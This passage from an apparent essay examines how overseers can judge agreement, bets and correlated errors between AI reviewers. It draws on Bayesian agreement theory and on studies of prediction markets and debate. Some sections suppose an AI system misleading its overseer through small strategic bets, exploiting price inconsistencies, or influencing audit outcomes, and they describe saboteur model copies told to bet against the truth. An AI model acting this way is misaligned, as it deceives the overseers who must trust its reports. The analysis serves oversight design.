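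Aaronson's guarantee applies only to probabilities under the agents' shared prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, they may fail to agree far more often than δ. Two agents can also nearly agree for many rounds and then diverge sharply. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition that prevents this, roughly that each agent's evidence adds less when more of the other's is already known. Under that condition, agents who come close to agreement stay close, and their shared estimate is also close to the one they would reach by pooling their evidence. Without it, lasting agreement can be slow. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) constructs cases in which the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of possible observations. Sending the observation itself would be much quicker, since one with 1,000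 possible values fits in ten bits.

Aaronson also draws attention to a property of rational conversations that an overseer could test. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 percent, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90 percent. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 percent on average, not a polite 10 or 15. (Strictly, the average has to cover every case in which Alice would have said 90 percent. In the 36-case example A always says 3/4, and B replies 1/4 in 12 cases and 1 in the other 24, which averages 3/4. But A, seeing its own result, could have predicted the 1/4.)

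The overseer can learn more than one conversation would show by collecting all the reviews in which A announced 0.8 and averaging B's replies. If the average is about 0.8, A and B are behaving like rational agents with a common prior. If it is 0.5, then either their priors differ, B is ignoring A, or the reviewed changes are unlike the ones their shared prior would predict.

### Agreement without a common prior

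Aaronson's bound assumes a common prior, which is in doubt here. Nayebi (2026) drops that assumption in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* and asks how much communication people and AI systems would then need to reach agreement.

In this framework, N agents have M tasks. In each task the world is in one of D states, and the agents estimate a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the state. They agree if, on every task, any two estimates are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. The distance between two priors, ν, is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each state. For priors of 0.7 and 0.3 on X, the difference is 0.4 for "flaw" and 0.4 for "clean", so ν is 0.8. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that training on human data may keep this distance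 small.

ν can be small even when A and B disagree widely about rare events. If A thinks one change in 100 is flawed and B thinks one in 1,000, ν is only 0.018, but their log-odds differ by 2.31, more than in the example with 0.7 and 0.3.

Nayebi proves that in the worst case the agents must exchange at least the following number of bits, leaving out constant factors:

| Method of reaching agreement | Bits needed |
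|---|---|
| Any method | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Methods that leave the posteriors no further apart than the priors were | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Methods that first build a common prior, with each bit having a limited effect on beliefs | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

There is also an upper limit. Nayebi describes a procedure that takes at most about MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, again leaving out constants.

Going from two reviewers and one claim to ten reviewers and fifty claims multiplies the minimum in the first row by 25 × 50, or 1,250. The number of states can matter even more. If 30 yes-or-no facts about a program bear on its safety, there are about a billion states, and both the last row of the table and the first term of the upper limit grow with that number. Nayebi concludes that people and AI systems should aim to agree on a short list of objectives and concentrate on the situations where mistakes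 are most dangerous. These limits describe worst cases, built to be difficult, and two reviewers discussing one claim face a much easier problem.

Nayebi's procedure may need time exponential in D when the agents have limited computing power. Even two agents that share a prior and accept an error of 1/2 could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe. That figure is an upper limit for one procedure, in which the agents imitate ideal Bayesians (only loosely in this example), so it doesn't show that practical systems can't agree. A result about small differences in priors is more useful to an overseer. Nayebi gives cases where agents that learn about each other by drawing samples need at least about 1/ν samples before they can start talking. If A and B differ only about a flaw that turns up in one program in a million, they may need on the order of a million samples to notice the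 difference.

However, the procedure behind the upper limit seems to work only if the agents' combined evidence is rich enough, and it can't remove a disagreement that rests on priors alone. The agents exchange messages until a single prior fits all their posteriors, and then adopt that prior. The proof assumes that agents who disagree will eventually surprise each other, and that each surprise narrows down the possible states. But suppose A's posterior is 0.7, B's is 0.3, and neither has any evidence left to share. Each already knows what the other will say, so no message surprises either of them, and no single prior yields both numbers.

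### Whether a prior can survive knowledge of its origin

After finding that conversation is not the main obstacle to agreement, Aaronson returned to the question of where different priors come from. If two people hold different opinions because they had different teachers, then they had the same prior before they met those teachers, and what looks like a difference in priors is a difference in experience. The same argument applies even to differences that come from their genes. But how much should people trust an opinion if they know they would hold the opposite one with different genes?

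*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) formalizes this worry as a theorem. It defines A's "pre-prior" as the beliefs A would hold before learning which priors it and B will receive. A is "pre-rational" if updating its pre-prior on who received which prior gives A's actual prior.

Let q be A's pre-prior. If A is pre-rational, then

q(X, given that A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3) = 0.7,

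q(X, given that A gets 0.3 and B gets 0.7) = 0.3.

So A has to believe that a flaw is more likely when A receives the higher prior than when B does. If A knows that a coin toss unrelated to the code assigned the priors, a flaw must be equally likely under either assignment, and A can't be pre-rational. To keep its 0.7, A must think that its own prior is correlated with whether the code has a flaw, and that B's prior is correlated with it only to the extent that B's prior varies with A's. B must think the reverse to keep its 0.3.

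Two agents can therefore have different priors and both be pre-rational, but only if they also disagree about where their priors came from. Hanson gives the example of two siblings, one of whom is more optimistic because of genes. Both had the same chance of inheriting those genes, and that chance didn't depend on whether the world had become a better place. If the siblings accept this, they have no basis for different priors.

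*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an online essay, sets out several replies, including one from Wei Dai. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that other coins land heads two times in three or one time in three. The robot learns how its belief was chosen, but its beliefs still obey the laws of probability, so they give it no reason to change. Hanson's condition shows that something is wrong but doesn't specify what the robot should believe instead. Hanson answered that one can propose a constraint on rationality without supplying a method for becoming rational from any starting point.

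Another reply is that no actual agent has a pre-prior, so it is unclear why anyone should have to satisfy a condition on pre-priors. A more general objection, which the essay associates with Yudkowsky, is that every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, and agents who gave up every belief produced by an imperfect process would have none left. A commenter adds that people who have already checked their forecasts against the facts and found them accurate learn nothing from hearing that they carry an optimism gene.

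The essay gives the example of a robot whose beliefs are sometimes rewritten by cosmic rays. A good designer would have the robot repair a belief once it learned that a ray had hit the relevant memory cell. The essay agrees with Hanson's intuition about the robot but acknowledges that it has no theory to support it. The same kind of repair seems right for a prior known to come from chance, since it is hard to see why a coin toss would be a better reason to keep a belief than a cosmic ray. The argument is much weaker when nobody knows what produced the difference.

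### When the origin is a training run

To find out why A starts at 0.7 and B at 0.3, a developer can repeat a training stage with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training) and ask the new model for its prior on the same kind of change. People can't be rerun this way, so they can only speculate about how they would have turned out with other genes.

If the priors of A's retrained versions range from 0.3 to 0.7, chance explains the difference between A and B. Neither has any reason to prefer its own prior, so averaging their log-odds, which here gives 0.5, would be sensible. If A's versions all stay near 0.7 and B's near 0.3, the difference comes from the data or the training method.

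Suppose A and B have different priors because A's training included a thousand audits of this team's work and B's did not. Then A's prior already includes evidence that B lacks, and the overseer should go back to step 2 and show B the audits. Many differences in priors between models may be like this. Two models built from the same base model have a common starting point in Aaronson's sense, and all their differences come from later training.

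The training method can distort a prior. If A's developer penalised it heavily for missed flaws and hardly at all for false alarms, A's 0.7 may reflect those penalties rather than an estimate of how common flaws are.

Hanson says A must believe that its prior would have been different had the facts been different, and retraining also allows a direct test of this. The developer can train one version on code in which 30 percent of changes are flawed and another on code in which 70 percent are. The process tracks the truth in this respect if the priors follow the rates, but not if both versions have a prior of 0.7. Repeating the whole training of a leading model would cost far too much, so developers would have to rerun only the later stages or use smaller models, which may behave differently.

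The overseer can often decide between the priors more simply by giving both systems descriptions of several hundred past changes without the code, asking for the probability that each change has a flaw, and comparing the answers with the audits. If 40 percent of such changes had flaws, then A's 0.7 is too high and B's 0.3 is a little too low, regardless of how each system arrived at its number.

### Whether both sides gain from such a bet

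Sometimes the two systems' priors will still differ after all this, and by the converse of the no-trade theorem there is then some bet that both would accept. Economists usually count a voluntary trade as an improvement because both parties prefer it, but Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, doubt that it is one when the trade depends on incompatible beliefs.

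In one exchange, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. In another, Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, and they bet a dollar on it. The equations for the two exchanges are identical, but Alice and Bob can both be right about what they like, while Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil.

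They propose counting a trade as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it and would still prefer it under some single shared belief. A ticket on X at 0.5 fails this test because, under any shared belief, one system's expected gain would be the other's expected loss. Hedging passes because both sides can benefit even when they agree on the probability. If A faces a penalty when the audit finds a flaw, it may pay 0.6 for a ticket that both sides think has a 0.5 chance of winning, since A gets protection and B gets an average profit of 0.1.

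A trade can pass even when the parties' beliefs differ, as long as it doesn't depend on the difference. In another of their examples, a founder gives her company a 90 percent chance of success and an investor gives it 30 percent. Both would want the investment if they shared the founder's estimate, so it passes. In a 2012 draft, Gilboa and colleagues recall a case in which two gentlemen are each 90 percent sure of winning a duel. Each would leave town if he thought his chance of dying was above 20 percent. Both want to fight, but there is no belief they could share under which both still would.

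Gilboa and colleagues claim only that mutual consent is a weak argument for such bets, not that the bets are worse than no bet. If A and B are playing for points, little is at stake and the overseer gets the information. But if they are trading with their users' money, the users as a group gain nothing and pay the fees.

Andrew Critch's *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017) showed that a bet of this kind can also arise when nobody has proposed one. The paper considers an AI system that acts on behalf of two principals, which are people or groups with different beliefs and goals. Suppose the system's policy is efficient, meaning that no other policy would look better to one principal without looking worse to the other, with each judging by their own beliefs. Then the policy acts as if it gave each principal a weight and, after every observation, multiplied that weight by the probability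 the principal had given to what happened, so the principal who predicted better gains influence. This rule has the same form as Bayes' rule, with principals in place of hypotheses.

For example, two teams share a reviewing system that will divide 100 hours of computing time between them after the audit. The first team gives X a probability of 0.7, the second gives it 0.3, and they start with equal weights. If each team values hours logarithmically, the efficient policy gives the first team 70 hours if the audit finds a flaw and 30 if it doesn't, and the second team gets the rest. Each team expects 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 hours, and both prefer this to a fixed 50. In effect, they have bet 20 hours on X. If they gave X the same probability, the weights would never shift.

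By Gilboa and colleagues' standard, this is no improvement, because no shared belief would lead both teams to expect more than 50 hours. If the teams bet anyway, their weights can quickly become unequal when they carry over from one audit to the next. Suppose that half of all changes contain flaws, so the teams are equally wrong, and neither ever revises its probability. If 15 of the next 25 audits find a flaw, the first team ends up with (7/3)⁵, or about 69, times the weight of the second. The probability that either team ends up with at least that large an advantage is about 42 percent. Teams that learned from the audits would avoid most of this imbalance, because their predictions would converge and the weights would stabilize.

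## When agreement between models is not independent evidence

If A and B both put the probability of a flaw at 0.1, neither will bet against the other, and in a subsidised market both will push the price down. Whether an overseer can treat this as two reviews that confirm each other depends on how often the two systems are wrong about the same changes.

In the original example, two "flaw" results from analyses that are each right 80 percent of the time raised the probability of a flaw from 0.5 to 0.94. That calculation assumed independent errors. In general, if two systems are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong at the rate

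p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of models that accept the same false claim. For A and B, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.16r. The table assumes that the error rates and the correlation are the same for flawed and clean changes.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Both right | Probability of a flaw after two "flaw" results |
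|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 64% | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 70.4% | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 15.2% | 75.2% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 0.80 |

If the correlation between two reviewers' errors is 1, the second review adds nothing. Betting corrects for the correlation only if the bettors know about it. Suppose A and B both find a flaw, and A moves the price to 0.8. If B assumes that their errors are independent, it will move the price to 0.94, even if the correlation is 0.7.

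### Why copies share errors

A and B can share errors without any coordination. If their training text barely mentions some kind of attack, both will probably miss it.

Random variation between copies of a model doesn't make their answers independent. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on 70 percent of questions, and a 10 percent chance on the rest. Two copies that answer separately will still have errors with a correlation of 0.6, because both usually fail on the same hard questions. A vote among many copies settles on the model's most common answer to each question. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the vote's accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct. In this example, a single copy is right 66 percent of the time, and a vote can't exceed 70 percent however many copies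 are added.

A model can also be consistently wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 sampled answers to each question. On 77 percent of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time, and that answer was wrong for 48 percent of those questions.

### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose N forecasters make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

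(Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²)/N² = σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N.

For n independent forecasters it would be σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)r),

which is the effective number of independent forecasters. Ten bettors with r = 0.70 count as about 1.4, and ten with r = 0.40 count as about 2.2. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so even a thousand bettors with r = 0.70 count as no more than 1.43. The idea is an old one. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

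The formula assumes that every pair of systems has the same correlation, and it doesn't account for constant bias. If every system overestimates the probability of a flaw by 0.1 on every change, their errors may be uncorrelated, but averaging won't remove the 0.1.

### A market made of copies

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a market could get more information from copies of the same model. They gave each copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, $100 to trade under the market scoring rule. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions, and each had one true and one false answer. The copies traded in turn for three rounds and could see the current price. Each named an answer and a confidence, and tickets were bought automatically whenever the confidence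 was above the price.

| Copies | Market accuracy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no market) | 70.2% | 1 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

If ten independent forecasters were each right 70 percent of the time, their majority vote would be right about 90 percent of the time. The results show that adding copies gained nothing, but the margins of error are too wide to establish Begin and colleagues' claim that the market does worse than a single copy.

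They also compared four families of small models. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families.

### Whether preference training is the cause

Begin and colleagues blame direct preference optimization (DPO), a training stage that makes a model more likely to give the answers that human or AI raters prefer. They compared models just before and just after this stage:

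| Model | Correlation before DPO | Correlation after DPO | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3%, 58.8% |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4%, 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9%, 78.1% |

The two models in each row differ only by this stage, which supports the view that it caused the rise in correlation. The Princeton result is the weakest evidence because the first model was barely better than chance, and guessing produces unrelated errors. The Tulu models started out more accurate, and their correlations still rose by 0.24 and 0.28.

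However, these are correlations between copies of one model, and they can rise even if the model's most common answer to every question stays the same. Suppose training makes the model in the earlier example give its usual answers more consistently, so that it is right 99 percent of the time on the easier questions and 1 percent of the time on the hard ones. The correlation between copies then rises from 0.60 to 0.95. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. When asked to produce random answers in given proportions, OLMo-2 models strayed further from those proportions after each stage of training that followed pretraining. To find out whether preference training also makes different companies' models more alike, someone would have to compare pairs of models from different companies before and after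 it.

### Markets and debates with saboteurs

Begin and colleagues also told some of the ten copies to work out the true answer and bet against it. They compared this market with a debate in which these saboteurs argued for the false answer and every copy read the others' arguments before answering again.

| Saboteurs out of ten | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
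| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better when most copies were honest and worse when most were not. Begin and colleagues' explanation is that misleading arguments spread faster than honest copies can correct them. (They also give 67.6 percent for a market without saboteurs, so the first row may carry the wrong label.)

The market may have held up partly because the saboteurs were not very good at sabotage. If they had reliably reversed the answers they would have given honestly, their errors would have correlated with those of the honest copies at about −0.70. The actual correlation was −0.33.

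These experiments used small models and a test designed to bring out misconceptions that models pick up from human writing, which probably raises the correlations. The two-option format is also a limitation, because two models that both get a question wrong must give the same wrong answer, whether they share a misconception or are both guessing.

### Larger and newer models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided the last problem by using questions with more options. They measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same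 architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong options tempt almost anyone. Whatever its cause, the agreement has the same effect on a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

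More recent models share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

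*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions. That would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody could have foreseen also counts as a shared error. If two forecasters both gave every flip of a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads, their errors would have a correlation of 1. The second forecaster would add no information, but neither would have made a mistake.

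In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of standard tests, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Choosing a model from another company therefore added much less independence than it did among Begin and colleagues' small models.

Chen also shows that pairwise correlations can hide the risk that every model fails at once. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong half the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on one change in eight. But if four cases are equally likely: only the first is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three, then all three are wrong on one change in four, even though the errors of any two reviewers are still uncorrelated. In a larger test of 67 models, all of them missed 17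 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model that Chen fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 percent. A few of the 17 problems may have wrong answers in the answer key, which would also make every model appear to fail.

### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is to mix model families. Begin and colleagues estimate that this raises the effective number of independent bettors in a group of ten to about 2.2, but that figure seems to assume that every pair comes from different families. Five copies each of Llama and Qwen would count as only about 1.9, since nearly half the pairs would still be copies of the same model. The overseer also has to pay for a second model, which may be less accurate than the first.

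Lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors, because shared errors also depend on each model's error rate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by training simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the models' internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind, that share rose slightly.

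A less accurate model can still improve a combined forecast. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best way to combine five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model, but removing it from the best combination reduced accuracy the most, because its forecasts were less like the others'. The study gives no margins of error, so the ranking is tentative.

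Begin and colleagues tried two simpler remedies with ten honest copies of a model. They gave the copies either different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, or different temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words).

| Ten copies with | Correlation | Effective number | Market accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same settings | 0.60 | 1.57 | 70.4% |
| Different temperatures | 0.45 | 1.99 | 66.0% |
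| Different roles | 0.44 | 2.05 | 73.2% |

Roles look best here, but other studies suggest that they can't do much alone. In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) had copies of one model play different medical specialists. They report that this made the copies' errors less correlated, but acknowledge that relying on a single model is still a problem. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) made three copies of GPT-5.5 a sceptic, an advocate and an expert, and their errors were still strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the expert. Ji also tried several rewrites of the role instructions, and the panel got 49 of 120 test items wrong under every version. Even when roles improve accuracy, they make it harder to infer a model's beliefs from its odds. If an overseer tells A to be a sceptic, A's odds will partly reflect that instruction.

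Raising the temperature mostly adds noise. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.5 for every copy, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.21 and the effective number rose to 3.4, but the accuracy of a single copy fell from 69.5 to 61.9 percent. A drop in the accuracy of individual copies can raise the effective number, because it compares a group with one of its own members.

The overseer can also give the systems different evidence. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, had three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast events from up to 20 documents. When all three read everything and then debated, their disagreement shrank by about three quarters and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. In another version, the researchers gave all three the same half of the documents and divided the rest among them. The copies then shared arguments and the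 documents they cited, but not their probabilities. This cut the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.165. On the same questions, the copies did just as well when they all read everything and only hid their probabilities. Dividing the evidence gave a clear further gain only on a second set of questions. Dividing files among software reviewers could cause serious problems, because some flaws are visible only to a reviewer who reads two files together.

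### Checking for shared errors

As an easy first check, the overseer can run the earlier test with a claim and its negation on both systems. This doesn't require any known answers. If A and B each accept both statements, they must have made the same error. Gorbett and colleagues found that this test caught between 30 and 78 percent of shared errors in models' text answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. It can't catch cases where both systems accept the false statement and reject the true one.

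The overseer should therefore test both systems on past changes that audits have settled before treating their agreement as confirmation. Suppose A and B are each wrong about 200 of 1,000 such changes. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same change in about 40 cases. If both are wrong in 152 cases, the correlation between their errors is (0.152 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.70. With a prior of 0.5, two "flaw" results then justify a probability of 0.83 that the change is flawed.

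The overseer should count missed flaws separately from false alarms, because the danger in two "clean" reports is a flaw that both systems missed. If 5 percent of changes have flaws, 1,000 past changes include only 50 flawed ones. Even if A and B never both missed the same flaw in those 50, they could still both be missing almost 6 percent of flaws (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). Testing more changes with known flaws would reduce this uncertainty. But the test can't reveal flaws that the auditors also missed, because it would count two "clean" reports on those changes as correct.

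## Bets between people and AI systems

A second AI system may share A's mistakes, so the overseer might prefer to bet against A directly. Suppose the overseer puts the probability of X at 0.5, and A offers to bet that the change has no flaw. Suppose the overseer also knows that half the time A has found out the truth and bets on it, and the rest of the time A picks a side at random.

If the code is clean, A bets against X with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If there is a flaw, A bets against X only when it guesses and happens to pick that side, which has probability 0.25. An offer to bet against X is three times as likely if the code is clean as if it is flawed, so the overseer's probability of a flaw should fall from 0.5 to 0.25. An offer to bet on X would have raised it to 0.75.

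The overseer can use these two numbers as prices. When A sells the overseer a ticket on X, A is betting against X, so the ticket is worth 0.25. When A buys one, it is worth 0.75. An overseer who buys at 0.25 and sells at 0.75 breaks even. For example, selling at 0.75 loses 0.25 when A knows there is a flaw and gains 0.25 on average when A is guessing, and these cases are equally common. Glosten and Milgrom (1985) used this reasoning to explain why dealers in financial markets buy at a lower price than they sell at, even if they have no costs to cover.

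If A knows the truth a fraction m of the time, its offer moves the overseer's log-odds up or down by ln((1 + m)/(1 − m)). If the overseer starts from a probability of 0.5, its break-even prices are (1 − m)/2 and (1 + m)/2, or 0.05 and 0.95 when m = 0.9. The more often A knows the truth, the more the overseer learns from its offer, and the worse the prices the overseer can give A without losing money on average.

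The betting also depends on A making offers when it is only guessing. If A knew it was guessing, it would not pay 0.75 for a ticket worth 0.5. Only informed offers would remain, so the overseer would have to quote 0 and 1, and the betting would stop, as the no-trade theorem predicts. Glosten and Milgrom's uninformed traders have other reasons to trade, such as needing cash. A would also need something to make it bet when uninformed, perhaps overconfidence or an instruction to bet on every change.

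### Accepting a bet or changing one's mind

A person offered a bet that looks favourable should either accept it or revise their beliefs until it no longer looks favourable. This is more sensible than the older idea that rational people should take either side of a bet at odds set by their own probability, because anyone who did that would lose money to someone who had already seen the answer.

The rule can explain some refusals that look insincere. Suppose the overseer is 99 percent sure the code is clean, and A offers to give the overseer 10 points if it is, in return for 500 if it isn't. At 99 percent, the overseer would expect to gain 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9 points by accepting. But if A knows the truth half the time, its offer triples the odds of a flaw from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 0.029, and the overseer would expect to lose 5 points. So the overseer can sincerely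 believe the 99 percent and still be right to refuse.

The overseer may also refuse for reasons unrelated to X, such as disliking risk, being short of points, or suspecting a trick they can't identify.

The online essay *Bets and updating* describes a harder case for the rule. On the eve of an election that you think is a toss-up, a stranger offers to pay you $20 if one candidate wins, in return for $10 if the other does. The offer might come from either of two superintelligences that both know who will win and can predict your response. Omega mainly wants your money, so it offers only bets that you will accept and lose. Omicron mainly wants to mislead you, so it offers only bets that you will refuse and that will move your beliefs the wrong way. If you accept, you are probably dealing with Omega and will lose, but if you refuse and change your beliefs about the election, Omicron has probably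 fooled you. The essay concludes that you may think the bet is very good and still not want to take it.

One commenter replies that sufficiently good predictors would never approach someone who neither accepts nor updates. That seems right, but this policy still fails against slightly worse predictors, because your response is evidence about who made the offer. You mostly lose the bets you accept and would mostly have won the ones you refuse, so you can't use a single probability both to decide whether to accept and as your belief after refusing.

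An AI system doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause this problem. Suppose A thinks a flaw is 80 percent likely but wants the overseer to accept the change. It offers to stake 10 points, at even odds, that the code is clean. If the overseer takes the bet, A expects to lose 6 points. But if the overseer accepts only one such offer in ten, A loses an average of just 0.6 points per offer, and if the overseer always refuses but still becomes more confident that the code is clean, A loses nothing. The overseer should therefore accept some offers at random and give little weight to bets whose stakes are small for A. The essay similarly warns that anyone who changes their mind completely over a five-cent bet will be very easy to fool.

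### Quoting odds to a known opponent

The overseer could instead ask A to name a price, then choose whether to buy or sell a ticket at it. This looks as if it should force A to be honest, in the way that letting one child cut a cake and the other choose encourages a fair cut. It doesn't if A knows what the overseer thinks. Suppose A believes X with probability 0.9, and the overseer believes it with probability 0.5 and learns nothing from the quote:

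| A's quote | What the overseer does | A's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Sells to A | 0 |
| 0.70 | Sells to A | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | Sells to A | 0.35 |
| 0.45 | Buys from A | −0.45 |

A does best by quoting just above 0.5. It would do the same if it believed X with probability 0.6, so the quote shows which side A favours and what A thinks the overseer believes, but not how confident A is.

An overseer who noticed this could infer from a quote of 0.55 that A thought a flaw was likely, and buy instead of selling. A might then anticipate that and shade its quote the other way. Once both sides reason about each other this way, the quote becomes even harder to interpret.

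It helps if the overseer keeps their own probability secret. Suppose A thinks the overseer's probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If A quotes q, the overseer sells with probability q and buys with probability 1 − q, so A's expected gain is

(0.9 − q)(2q − 1).

This is highest at q = 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and A's belief of 0.9. An overseer who knew A was reasoning this way could infer that belief from q.

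A more reliable solution is for a third party to pay A by a proper scoring rule, so that A's payment depends only on its report and the audit. If A's probability is 0.9, it expects a Brier penalty of 0.09 for reporting 0.9 and about 0.21 for reporting 0.55. A can no longer profit from the overseer's mistakes, so it has no reason to tailor its report to them.

### Where an AI system's winnings come from

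Suppose A has won points from the overseer over several hundred bets, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A may have better evidence or judgement, but it could also be exploiting the overseer's inconsistencies, starting from a better prior, or influencing the results.

To test whether one side has better evidence or judgement, the overseer should compare the two sides' recorded probabilities instead of their profits. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a standard decomposition of the Brier score to divide a forecaster's advantage into resolution and reliability. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently, and reliability is how closely the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies.

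Suppose half of all code changes have flaws and a human overseer always says 0.5, for a Brier score of 0.25. An AI system, A, says 0.8 for half the changes and 0.2 for the rest, and flaws turn up at exactly those rates. A's score is 0.16, and its whole lead of 0.09 is resolution, so A can evidently tell flawed code from clean code. The overseer can then read everything A read and forecast again, to test whether A's lead comes from better evidence or better judgement. If A is still ahead, it is probably better at judging the evidence.

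A difference in priors shows up as a gap in reliability. Suppose the overseer says 0.7 for every change and A says 0.5 for every change. A scores 0.25 and the overseer 0.29. Neither can tell one change from another, so the whole gap is in reliability, and A wins only because it has a better idea of how common flaws are. Telling the overseer the true rate should end A's profits. But overconfidence also harms reliability, so the overseer should check this explanation by comparing the probabilities both sides gave before seeing the code.

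A may not need to know anything about the code to exploit the overseer's inconsistencies. The overseer can detect a Dutch book by working out A's worst possible result before the audit. If even that is a gain, the profit is not evidence about X. A may instead profit from prices that vary with the overseer's mood or the wording of the question. To test for this, the overseer can trade with a simple program that has the overseer's past prices but not the code. If the program wins about as much as A does, A's profits probably come from the overseer's inconsistencies.

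The overseer can measure A's influence on the audit by waiting until A has placed its bets, then randomly choosing half of the changes and cutting off A's access to the code and the auditor for that half. Suppose that among changes on which A holds a ticket for X, the audit finds flaws in 60 percent of those where A kept its access and 50 percent of those where it lost access. A's influence then accounts for about 10 percentage points of the 60 percent. This assumes that A can't do anything before the random choice that would affect the audit later.

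### How AI and human forecasters compare

How much people should learn from an AI system's bets depends partly on how good its forecasts are. The best evidence comes from questions about public events. The forecasting site Metaculus has run a series of contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. In the scores that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports, 0 would mean that the two teams did equally well:

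| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

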